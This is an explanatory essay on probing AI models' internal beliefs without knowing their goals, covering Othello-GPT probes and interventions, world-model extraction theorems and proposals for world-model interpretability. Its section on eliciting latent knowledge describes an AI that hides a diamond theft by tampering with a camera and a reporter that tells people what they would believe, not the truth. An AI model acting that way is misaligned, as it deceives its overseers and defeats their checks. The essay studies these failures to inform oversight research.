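# Reading a model's beliefs about the world without knowing its goals

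## What it means to read beliefs when goals are unknown

A neural network turns an input into an output through many steps of arithmetic, and the intermediate results can contain information about the world that never appears in the output. Over the past decade, researchers have built small tools that recover such information, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is true. Using these tools doesn't require knowing what the network is trying to achieve, or whether it is trying to achieve anything. This makes them interesting for AI safety, where people want to find out what a model takes to be true even if they cannot determine its goals.

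The board game Othello provides a small, well-studied example. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules, a picture of the board or a reward for winning. Each of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc counted as one "word" and each game as one sentence, and the model learned to predict the next word. Every move in Othello traps opposing discs between two of the mover's own and turns them over, so the colour of a square late in a game can depend on many earlier moves. After Othello-GPT has processed the first twenty moves of a game, researchers can test whether anything inside it corresponds to the discs now on the board. The answer turned out to be largely yes, and it doesn't depend on whether the model wants to win.

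### Belief and goal

For these experiments, a belief can be defined as an internal state that tracks facts about the world and that the network uses to produce its output. A goal is whatever ranks outcomes for a system and, together with its beliefs, determines what it does. Neither definition assumes consciousness. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from human championships. After the same twenty moves, both versions face the same board and could represent it in the same way, even though training encourages one to treat all legal moves alike and the other to favour a strong player's moves.

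Philosophers have often defined belief and desire together. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Stalnaker, who defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, "whatever they are", if the thing believed were true. Because the same belief can accompany many different desires, behavior alone is a poor guide to what someone believes. A person who leaves the umbrella at home may expect sunshine or may enjoy the rain. Reading beliefs from a model's activations is an attempt to identify them directly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats internal representations and stable dispositions to act as separate requirements for a mind with beliefs and desires, and a decoded activation is evidence only about the representations.

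One reason to start with beliefs is that a goal need not exist as a separate part of the system. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues note in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) that people say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, whether or not anything inside it reflects that intention. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried and failed to train a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different settings of the weights achieve the same goal. This is weak evidence about large language models because the networks were tiny, the tasks were artificial, and the classifier was given raw weights rather than data from the network as it ran.

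Sen Sharma and colleagues have more encouraging results. They gave a code-writing model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks, and they could decode the next sub-task before the model began to write it. The decoded description matched about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and at least 90% of the time three tokens before the new code began. So goals can be read in principle. But in the main experiment the prompt stated the sub-goals, and the researchers argue that the model keeps re-reading them there. Decoding a goal that someone wrote in the prompt is a different task from decoding one that nobody stated, although the researchers also report informative readings of a misaligned model's intentions.

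It is hard for a system to be competent without representing facts about the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a version of this claim for agents that can pursue goals made of several successive steps. A world model is internal structure that represents the state of the environment or how that state changes. If the agent succeeds often enough, an algorithm can reconstruct from its choices how the environment responds to actions. The reconstruction is more accurate when the agent fails less often or can handle longer sequences of steps. The guarantee is trivial for an agent limited to single-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments with hidden information and chance, and to less general agents.

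The theorem does not show where a network holds its facts or in what format, because the algorithm uses only the network's choices, not its internal workings. A system can also perform well on a small task without a model of anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly. Researchers therefore have to check whether a given network represents a given fact.

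### Layers and activations

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in this case, moves. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, 512 of them in Othello-GPT, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, of which Othello-GPT has eight. Inside a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence. A small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing list and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

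$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the lists after layer $\ell$. A last step converts the final list into a score for each possible next move.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Twenty moves into a game, Othello-GPT has produced 160 activations (8 layers × 20 positions), and a researcher can copy or change any of them while the network runs. Each activation is a point in a space with 512 dimensions. If a property of the world varies as the point moves along a certain line, that line gives a direction for the property.

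### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure.

For Othello, the researcher feeds many games through the trained network and records the activation at one layer after the latest move. An ordinary program that applies the rules works out the true state of, say, square F5, and this becomes the label. Li and colleagues fitted their probes on 80% of these pairs of activations and labels and measured errors on the remaining 20%. Testing on separate pairs matters because a probe with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples.

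A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number and $p$ is the probability of "yes". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the correct labels receive high probability.

In an invented example, a network's activations have only two numbers, and the property is "F5 holds a black disc". Training the probe yields $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. For the activation (2, 1), the score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the probability of black is 0.88. For (0, 1), the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The point (1, 1) scores 0, so it lies on the boundary. Moving from (2, 1) to (3, 3) leaves the score at 2 because that step is at right angles to $w$. Only movement along $w$ changes the reading, so $w$ is the direction the probe has found.

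With more than two options, the probe computes one score per option. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2 for black, 0 for white and −1 for empty give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

A linear probe can only draw straight boundaries. Suppose instead that F5 is black whenever the two numbers have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the black points from the white ones. A nonlinear probe adds an intermediate layer, typically one that sets negative values to zero. If one unit in that layer takes $h_1 + h_2$ and another takes $-h_1 - h_2$, their outputs sum to 2 at the black points and 0 at the white ones, so a threshold between 0 and 2 separates the two colors.

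The choice between the two kinds of probe depends on what one wants to learn. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports an argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information an activation holds, but that quantity is rarely of interest. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same kind of data printed as raw computer code. The code contains more information, but only the picture would help someone who has to run from the lion. Later layers of a network cannot add information about the input, yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, because the layers had put the information into a form that a linear probe could use.

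### Scoring a detector

When a probe serves as an alarm, accuracy is a poor summary because the result depends on the threshold. Suppose a probe assigns scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three false statements and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four true ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three false statements and one of the four true ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive and still flags the same two false statements.

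AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The example has twelve pairs of a positive and a negative case, and the detector scores the positive case higher in eleven of them, so its AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm when false statements are rare. If 100 statements in a million are false, a detector that catches all of them with a 1% false-positive rate also flags about 10,000 true ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct.

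### Did the probe do the work?

A probe that predicts the board may have found the board in the activations, or it may have learned to calculate the board from traces of the moves that remain there. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can do on its own in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise, and compared accuracy on these labels with accuracy on real parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, while an MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLP could have achieved nearly all of its score by memorising.

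Belinkov notes that this control suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is less clear, which matters for decoding truth. Results with random labels can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the method that was most selective on other tests was the least selective on a control task. Researchers have since adapted the controls to the specific confounds they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares each probe with one whose training labels were shuffled among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

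Another comparison uses a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. These weights preserve much of the information in the input, so a probe on the untrained network usually beats guessing. Alain and Bengio saw probe error on handwritten digits fall from 8% to 2% across untrained layers. A probe's accuracy on the trained network should therefore be compared with its accuracy on the untrained one rather than with chance.

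Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add the condition that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input yields the same property. In Othello, a linear function of the move list can determine whether a square is occupied, because it only has to check whether anyone has played there. A linear probe that reports occupancy is therefore not evidence of learning. No similarly simple function of the move list gives the colour of the disc on a square.

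### Does the network use it?

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in the model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word, and nothing the pond does depends on it.

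An intervention tests whether a network uses the information a probe reads by changing the network's activations during a run. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the probe read one square differently, let the network finish running, and checked whether its predicted moves fitted the altered board. The moves must fit that board rather than merely change, because a large enough disturbance will change any network's output.

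Erasure works the other way round and removes the decoded property. For a linear probe the formula is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the two-number example, (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1.6). Every activation now scores −1, so the probe can no longer distinguish black from white. If the network's output also gets worse, the network was probably using the erased information. A third technique, activation patching, copies part of an activation from one run into another. Millière and Buckner describe a model that completes a sentence about Germany's capital with "Paris" after receiving part of an activation from its run on a sentence about France.

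Negative results are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after erasure does not prove that a network doesn't use the erased information, because it may hold a second copy. They also warn that imperfect erasure can damage other concepts. Belinkov contrasts an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, in which changes guided by a probe improved a model's grammar, with one by Elazar and colleagues, in which removing easily decoded properties did not always hurt performance much. Because a property can be decodable without being used, each new property needs its own test.

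### From belief to conduct

Suppose a reading passes all these tests, and Othello-GPT encodes F5 as black and relies on that in its predictions. An observer can use the reading to narrow down which moves are legal, but not to tell whether a player with that picture of the board would try to win, try to lose or move at random. Barez and colleagues accept the use of probes to flag cases for closer study, but they list "evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results" among the inappropriate uses.

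Reading a model's beliefs raises three questions: whether the information is in the network, whether the network uses it as a belief, and what it implies about the model's conduct. Held-out tests and controls can show that the information is there. Showing that the network uses it as a belief requires interventions and some further criteria, including that the state can be mistaken. The model's conduct also depends on its goals, which a probe for facts does not measure.

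## Theory: what behaviour hides and what an internal reading could add

An agent's choices are evidence about its beliefs and goals together. Separating the two requires either an assumption about what the agent wants or a way to look inside it.

Consider an agent deciding whether to press a button. If the button is safe, pressing it brings a gain $g$, and if it is unsafe, pressing it brings a loss $l$. The agent gives probability $p$ to its being safe. An agent that maximises expected utility weighs the value of each outcome by its probability, so it presses when

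$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

An agent with $p = 0.9$, a gain of 1 and a loss of 5 presses the button because its expected gain of 0.9 exceeds its expected loss of 0.5. An agent with $p = 0.2$, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1 also presses, because its expected gain of 2 exceeds its expected loss of 0.8. An onlooker sees the same press from both, although the first agent is fairly sure that the button is safe, while the second thinks it probably isn't but wants the gain much more than it fears the loss.

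Suppose researchers could decode the probability and found that it was 0.9. That would rule out the agent that expects trouble, but many different goals would remain possible. Rearranging the inequality gives $l/g < p/(1-p) = 9$, so the loss matters to the agent less than nine times as much as the gain. This is true of an agent that minds the loss eight times as much as it values the gain, an agent that is indifferent to the loss, and an agent that would enjoy causing it.

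Readings over several decisions narrow the range. If the stakes stay the same and the agent presses at a decoded probability of 0.9 but refuses at 0.8, the ratio lies between 4 and 9. Reading beliefs is therefore useful even to someone who mainly wants to know the agent's goals. The inference assumes that the agent maximises expected utility using the decoded probability. In some experiments, however, language models have acted in ways that did not match their decoded beliefs.

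### A goal to match any belief

The button example is one case of a general fact. Write $u(a,s)$ for the value of taking action $a$ when the world is in state $s$, and $p(s)$ for the agent's probability of that state. Take any other set of probabilities $p'$ that rules out none of the states the agent considers possible. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s) \;=\; \sum_s p'(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

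The left side is the agent's expected utility. The right side is the expected utility of a different agent, which believes $p'$ and whose values in each state are multiplied by $p(s)/p'(s)$. To turn the belief 0.9/0.1 into 0.5/0.5, the factors are 1.8 for the safe state and 0.2 for the unsafe one. The gain of 1 becomes 1.8 and the loss of 5 becomes 1, so the new agent compares 0.9 with 0.5, as the old one did. Every action has the same expected utility for both agents, so offering them more options will not tell them apart.

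Betting doesn't solve this problem. If a ticket pays a dollar when the button is safe, an agent that assigns probability 0.9 to the button being safe and values a dollar at 1 in either state will pay up to 90 cents for it. The rescaled agent assigns probability 0.5 but values a dollar at 1.8 if the button is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. It values the ticket at 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and a certain dollar at 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, so it also pays up to 90 cents. We can infer the agent's belief from the bet only if we already know that it values a dollar equally in both states, which is an assumption about its goals.

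Decision theorists have long made assumptions of this kind. Savage's representation theorem recovers a unique set of beliefs and a unique utility function from an agent's preferences if those preferences cover all available actions and satisfy strong rationality axioms. *General agents contain world models* objects that most current AI systems violate the axioms. The paper adds that a world model fitted this way need not reflect anything the agent has learned. One might assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions at random, though acting at random requires no knowledge of the world.

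Inferring preferences is even harder when the agent is irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) split behaviour into a reward, what the agent wants, and a planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions, including its biases and mistakes. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. They proved that picking the simplest pair, as scientists do with competing theories, doesn't single out the right one.

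The argument starts from any planner and reward that together produce the agent's behaviour, including the true pair. A small program can compute that behaviour by running the planner on the reward, and another can convert the behaviour into an absurd pair that fits it equally well. One such pair has a perfectly rational planner and a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. Another has a planner that follows the observed behaviour by rote and a reward of zero everywhere. A third has a planner that perfectly minimises its reward, which is the first pair's reward with the signs reversed. These absurd pairs are at most a fixed amount more complex than the simplest pair, so their complexity is not a good reason to reject them.

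A chess player who loses her queen may have blundered while trying to win, or she may have wanted to lose it. Most people would say she blundered, based on what they already assume about human players. Decoding beliefs would help in some cases like this. If a reading showed that she thought the attacked square was safe, the loss would look like a mistake about the board. If it showed that she saw the threat, it would still be unclear whether she had planned badly or had an odd goal.

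### Recovering a world model from choices

The extraction theorem in *General agents contain world models* shows how to derive an agent's world model from its behaviour and a goal it has been given. It complements two better-known problems. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between states don't change over time. The agent sees the full state and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. A basic goal is to reach some state, or take some action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. The experimenter can combine basic goals into ordered sequences and join sequences with "or". The number of goals in a sequence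 is its depth, $n$. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a sequence of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

The agent has to be competent, but not perfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve some goal half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must achieve it at least 40% of the time, and this must hold for every goal up to depth $n$. Let $P$ be the true chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let $\hat{P}$ be the estimate that an algorithm extracts from the agent's choices. The theorem guarantees

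$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition's true chance is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the estimate from goals of depth 101 is within 0.07 of the true chance. For an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may do only a tenth as well as the best one, the error bound is 0.22 at the same depth, but it drops to 0.02 at depth 10,001. So an agent that can achieve long-range goals, even unreliably, must have a good model. Rare events are an exception. If the true chance is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is 0.014 even for a perfect agent. This is larger than the chance itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

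The algorithm works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time, and the experimenter wants to recover that number. The agent must pull the lever ten times, returning to it after each pull, and can choose to aim for the gate opening at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The experimenter can tell its choice from how it acts. When $r$ is 6, a good agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. When $r$ is 7, it chooses "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. From the switch at 7, the experimenter can infer that the probability of the gate opening is between roughly 0.65 and 0.74. More pulls narrow this interval, but an imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which widens it.

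This depth is necessary. The researchers prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. An agent that wants the gate open at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

This inference depends on the experimenter setting the agent's goals. Imagine an agent that knows the probability is 70% but dislikes open gates, so it switches to "at most $r$" as soon as $r$ reaches 4. The experimenter would infer a probability between about 0.35 and 0.45. The theorem still holds, because it assumes a competent agent, and this one chooses "at most 4", which succeeds about 5% of the time, over an alternative that would succeed 95% of the time. But an experimenter who doesn't know the true odds can't detect this, and so can't tell an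 odd goal from a false belief, as in the button example.

The agent's picture of the world can also differ from the real world. The theorem recovers the true probabilities, on the grounds that no agent could perform this well without having learned them. A variant of the result recovers the agent's own beliefs by assuming instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same algorithm then returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. This comes closer to reading beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it.

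The researchers tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and found that every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the accuracy of the models extracted from them. Those models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. The theorem's conditions seem stricter than the method needs, at least in an environment this small. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if they are capable enough.

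The result gives some reason for optimism about probing activations. An agent's choices depend on its activations, so if the choices encode a world model, the activations must as well. An internal reading could also show more than behaviour does, since an agent may know a great deal and still plan badly. The researchers are warier of testing such readings with interventions. They argue that expecting a competent response to the altered state already presupposes a causal world model, so using that response to prove that one exists risks circularity. This warning seems fair for full predictive models, but it is less of a problem for the narrower claim that a network uses one decoded fact, because the intervention can fail to produce the predicted change.

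### Certifying a world model piece by piece

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) argues that no realistic agent is competent at every goal, as the theorem requires. It proves that if an imperfect agent acts only on the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often than that. Small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99% as well as the best agent on one step will succeed less than 1% as often over 500 repetitions of that step. A single weakness of this kind makes the theorem's guarantee useless for every part of the world, including parts the agent knows perfectly.

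Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. They construct goals for which the best achievable success rate depends on only one transition probability, such as the chance that a key opens a door, and they ask for competence at those goals alone. For a failure rate below 0.5, the error then satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

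In experiments at depth 100, this bound came to 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original theorem. The improvement is limited to agents with low failure rates and goals of moderate depth. The new bound's first term shrinks with depth but its second doesn't, so for a transition with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the original bound is tighter beyond a depth of roughly 530.

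The researchers also built a maze with 625 states and placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed certification, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by near-optimal routes but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This demonstrates well that the certificate separates reliable parts of a model from unreliable ones. But the researchers gave the agent an explicit, incomplete model of the maze to plan with, so the result is not evidence that agents develop such models.

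Certification also requires the true probability of each transition it checks, or a good estimate from a simulator or logged data. Lu and colleagues show what can go wrong without this outside reference. If an agent performs badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as performing well. An observer who assumes the agent is competent and infers its world model from its behaviour could end up with that false model. The observer also can't conclude that the agent's failures come from false beliefs, since poor planning would produce them too. Certification is therefore best suited to auditing an agent in an environment the auditor already understands, and is less useful for learning what a system knows that its overseers don't.

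### Would a readable world model be enough?

If these difficulties were solved, researchers could read everything a powerful AI knew about the world. They could inspect its concepts, add or remove some, and use its world model to run simulations, even if its plans and values stayed hidden. Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, argues that this access would be enough for alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue what people intend.

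The argument starts from a difficulty in specifying goals. People care about things such as honesty or the welfare of others, which no sensor measures directly. Developers therefore train AI on things that they can measure, and the AI may learn to pursue the measurement. A readable world model would contain many of the abstract concepts themselves, and developers could point an AI at one of those instead. Ruthenis suggests three ways to do this:

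- Fine-tune the existing AI so that it pursues the chosen concept and not some shallow correlate of it.
- Throw away everything except the world model and train a new decision-making system on top of it, with the chosen concept as its target from the beginning.
- Write a general-purpose search procedure by hand and run it on the extracted world model.

Fine-tuning keeps whatever values the AI has already formed, and these could interfere. Starting again with only the world model avoids this problem. So does writing the search by hand, but that would require a much better understanding of how intelligence works. The essay considers four possible targets for the AI, which are human values, the process by which people work out their values, corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), and interpreting instructions as their author meant them. If none of these worked, people could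 still consult the world model as an oracle.

The case that such a reading is achievable rests on two ideas. The first, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the most efficient concepts are largely features of the world, so different minds should converge on them and people should recognise them. The second is that many parts of an AI would need to use its world model, which would push that model towards a stable and consistent format. Someone who worked out the format could read the whole world model at once. Values and rules of thumb face no such pressure and could be stored without any consistent format.

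Ruthenis acknowledges evidence against this picture. Researchers had used a technique called ROME to edit single facts in language models, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model answered questions about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but didn't mention the tower in conversations about Rome. If the model had a unified store of facts, the edit would have affected both. Ruthenis favours the explanation that researchers had failed to find the unified model, that such models appear only in more capable systems, or some of both. That may be right, but it makes the prediction hard to test on the systems people can study.

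One of several readers who objected in the comments wrote that knowing an agent's concepts isn't enough to know how it will act, because two agents with the same concepts and different purposes behave very differently. Ruthenis replied that this was compatible with the proposal, since one can know what a paperclip is without wanting to make more. The plan is to learn the concepts from one system and build another that cares about the right ones. The objector then raised the risk of a false positive, a scheme that looks sound but isn't, and thought this was reason enough to leave some ideas alone.

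Another reader pointed out that an AI can hold several overlapping versions of a concept and lack others altogether, depending on its training. If so, developers can't expect to find a good target in an arbitrary AI's world model and would have to influence how it learns. The reply conceded that this might be true of "human values" but not of more concrete targets such as corrigibility, and added that the essay takes the natural abstraction hypothesis as a premise. Other commenters were confident about finding chairs, trees and dogs in a world model but much less confident about finding values. This seems the most serious objection, because the proposal depends on abstract concepts, for which the evidence is weakest.

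The exchange also makes clear that reading an existing system's beliefs would give developers materials for building a safer one, but would not reveal what the existing system is trying to do. A possible exception is an AI that understood itself well, because a complete reading of its beliefs would include those about its own goals. Ruthenis advises against relying on this, because an AI with such an accurate view of itself might be dangerous to inspect.

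Two years later, *Research Agenda* (2025), also by Ruthenis, moved further away from decoding. It proposes building a world model with no agent attached, written in a symbolic language that people can follow. A process would compress a large body of data into the shortest possible description, with length measured in a language such as Python, on the theory that this description would also be well organised. Ruthenis considers the theory for learning abstractions from suitable data fairly developed, but the problem of sorting raw data into suitable sets almost untouched. Ruthenis also acknowledges that a process powerful enough to produce such a model might itself be dangerous.

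### Why a truthful reporter is hard to train

Training a model to answer questions about its beliefs may not reveal what it believes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, explains why, using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery, and a camera films the room. The AI's core component is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

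Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video looks fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor would have to account for the tampering, so the information that the diamond is gone should be somewhere inside the predictor. The same worry arises for extraction from behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* leaves open what one can recover from an agent that is good only at goals phrased in terms of observations, such as "the camera shows a diamond".

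Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal processing and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Such questions are about physical objects, not the AI's goals, so an honest answer would help even if those goals remained unknown. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it stays truthful in cases they can't judge.

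To see how this could fail, the researchers suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of others. The two nets can have different variables. The predictor's might record what is at every point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. Two very different reporters could come out of training:

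- The direct translator takes the predictor's conclusions and converts them into human terms. It checks the predictor's record of each location, finds the diamond in the thief's bag and reports that it is gone.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions and works out what a person would conclude from them. It sees a diamond on the screen and reports that the diamond is safe.

People understand what happened in the training examples, so their judgements match the truth. A reporter that tells the truth and one that simulates human judgement therefore give the same answers, and training can't separate them because their error is the same. When people make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and scores better than the truthful reporter.

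A probe on activations made of two numbers can show the same thing. The first number is 1 if the diamond is in the room and −1 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if a person watching would think it is there and −1 if they wouldn't. In every training example the person is right, so the activations are all (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads the truth and one with weights (0, 1) reads the person's opinion. Both classify every training example correctly, as does a mixture such as (0.5, 0.5). The first two give different answers only when the person is wrong, as at (−1, 1), where the diamond is gone but the person thinks it is there. High accuracy on held-out examples like the training ones therefore doesn't show which the probe has learned.

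More informative data might help. ARC considered having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool people who were watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose people could discover a hundred flaws in the camera software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while the observer checks three others and notices nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it.

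The fix fails because a better simulator can pass the new test. This simulator still reasons with human concepts, but far more thoroughly than the observer, checking all hundred flaws, including number 9. It agrees with the operator's labels whenever the predictor itself detects the trick, so the test gives the direct translator no advantage. When the AI later finds an attack based on some physical effect in the camera's transistors that no human understands, the direct translator would report it but the improved simulator would not.

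ARC extends this approach in two steps, first giving the human operator AI assistance to learn new science and then having people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. Assistance may not be enough because ordinary training can discover things more efficiently than any process that people can follow. The best-predicting net may have no variable for "diamond", so people could label only the video. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data alone won't solve the problem in the worst case and that training must also favour the direct translator in some other way.

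"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" studies the worst case. In its method, one side proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes any consistent situation in which it would fail, however unlikely. The argument shows that good training results don't guarantee an honest reporter. It doesn't show that a network would actually learn the human simulator, and the paper treats it as plausible that translating what the predictor already knows would be the more natural solution. One response is contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for truth without human labels. Another is to study cases where people can be wrong but researchers can still look up the right answer, such as the position on a game board.

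## Board positions decoded from game-playing transformers

Board games are useful for studying decoded beliefs because a short program can check whether a decoded position is correct, even if no person has ever seen that position. Othello-GPT receives only the list of moves, so if its activations contain the position, the network must have computed it from those moves.

Li and colleagues first tested whether the model had learned to make legal moves. They took its most likely next move at every point in games outside its training data and counted the illegal ones. The version trained on 20 million random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The version trained on championship games, of which they had only about 140,000, did so 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network 93.29% of the time.

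Memorised games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another model on 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5. When tested on games that did, it still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Its training data may have included some of the test positions, reached through other move orders, but not the same sequences of moves.

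### Reading the position

Li and colleagues fitted probes for every square to classify it as black, white or empty. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error for each kind of probe across all layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

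Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Nonlinear probes did much better than linear ones on the trained networks, but barely better on the untrained one. If the nonlinear probes had been calculating the board themselves from traces of the moves, they would probably have done well on the untrained network too.

In the network trained on random games, the nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. Nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had last changed some moves earlier, and less accurate on squares that had last changed very recently or very long ago.

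### Editing the position

To find out whether the network uses this position to predict moves, Li and colleagues changed it during a run:

1. They ran the network on part of a game as far as the fourth layer and used the probe to read the position at the latest move.
2. They chose a new position that differed in one square, for example with a black disc on E6 in place of a white one.
3. They adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe reported the new position.
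4. They ran the next layer. It partly restored the old disc, because it also drew on information that the edit had not touched. They therefore repeated the edit after every layer up to the last.
5. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves in the new position.

Each small step in the third stage follows the rule

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

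where $x$ is the activation, $B'$ is the new board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ is from that board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training normally reduces an error by changing a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the activation changes.

If the new position has N legal moves, the score takes the network's N most likely moves and counts the illegal ones it includes and the legal ones it leaves out. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors per position without an edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 is about one illegal move in every 17 positions.

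The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for these boards, since they never occur in a game. This is strong evidence that the network applies something like the rules of Othello to whatever position its activations represent.

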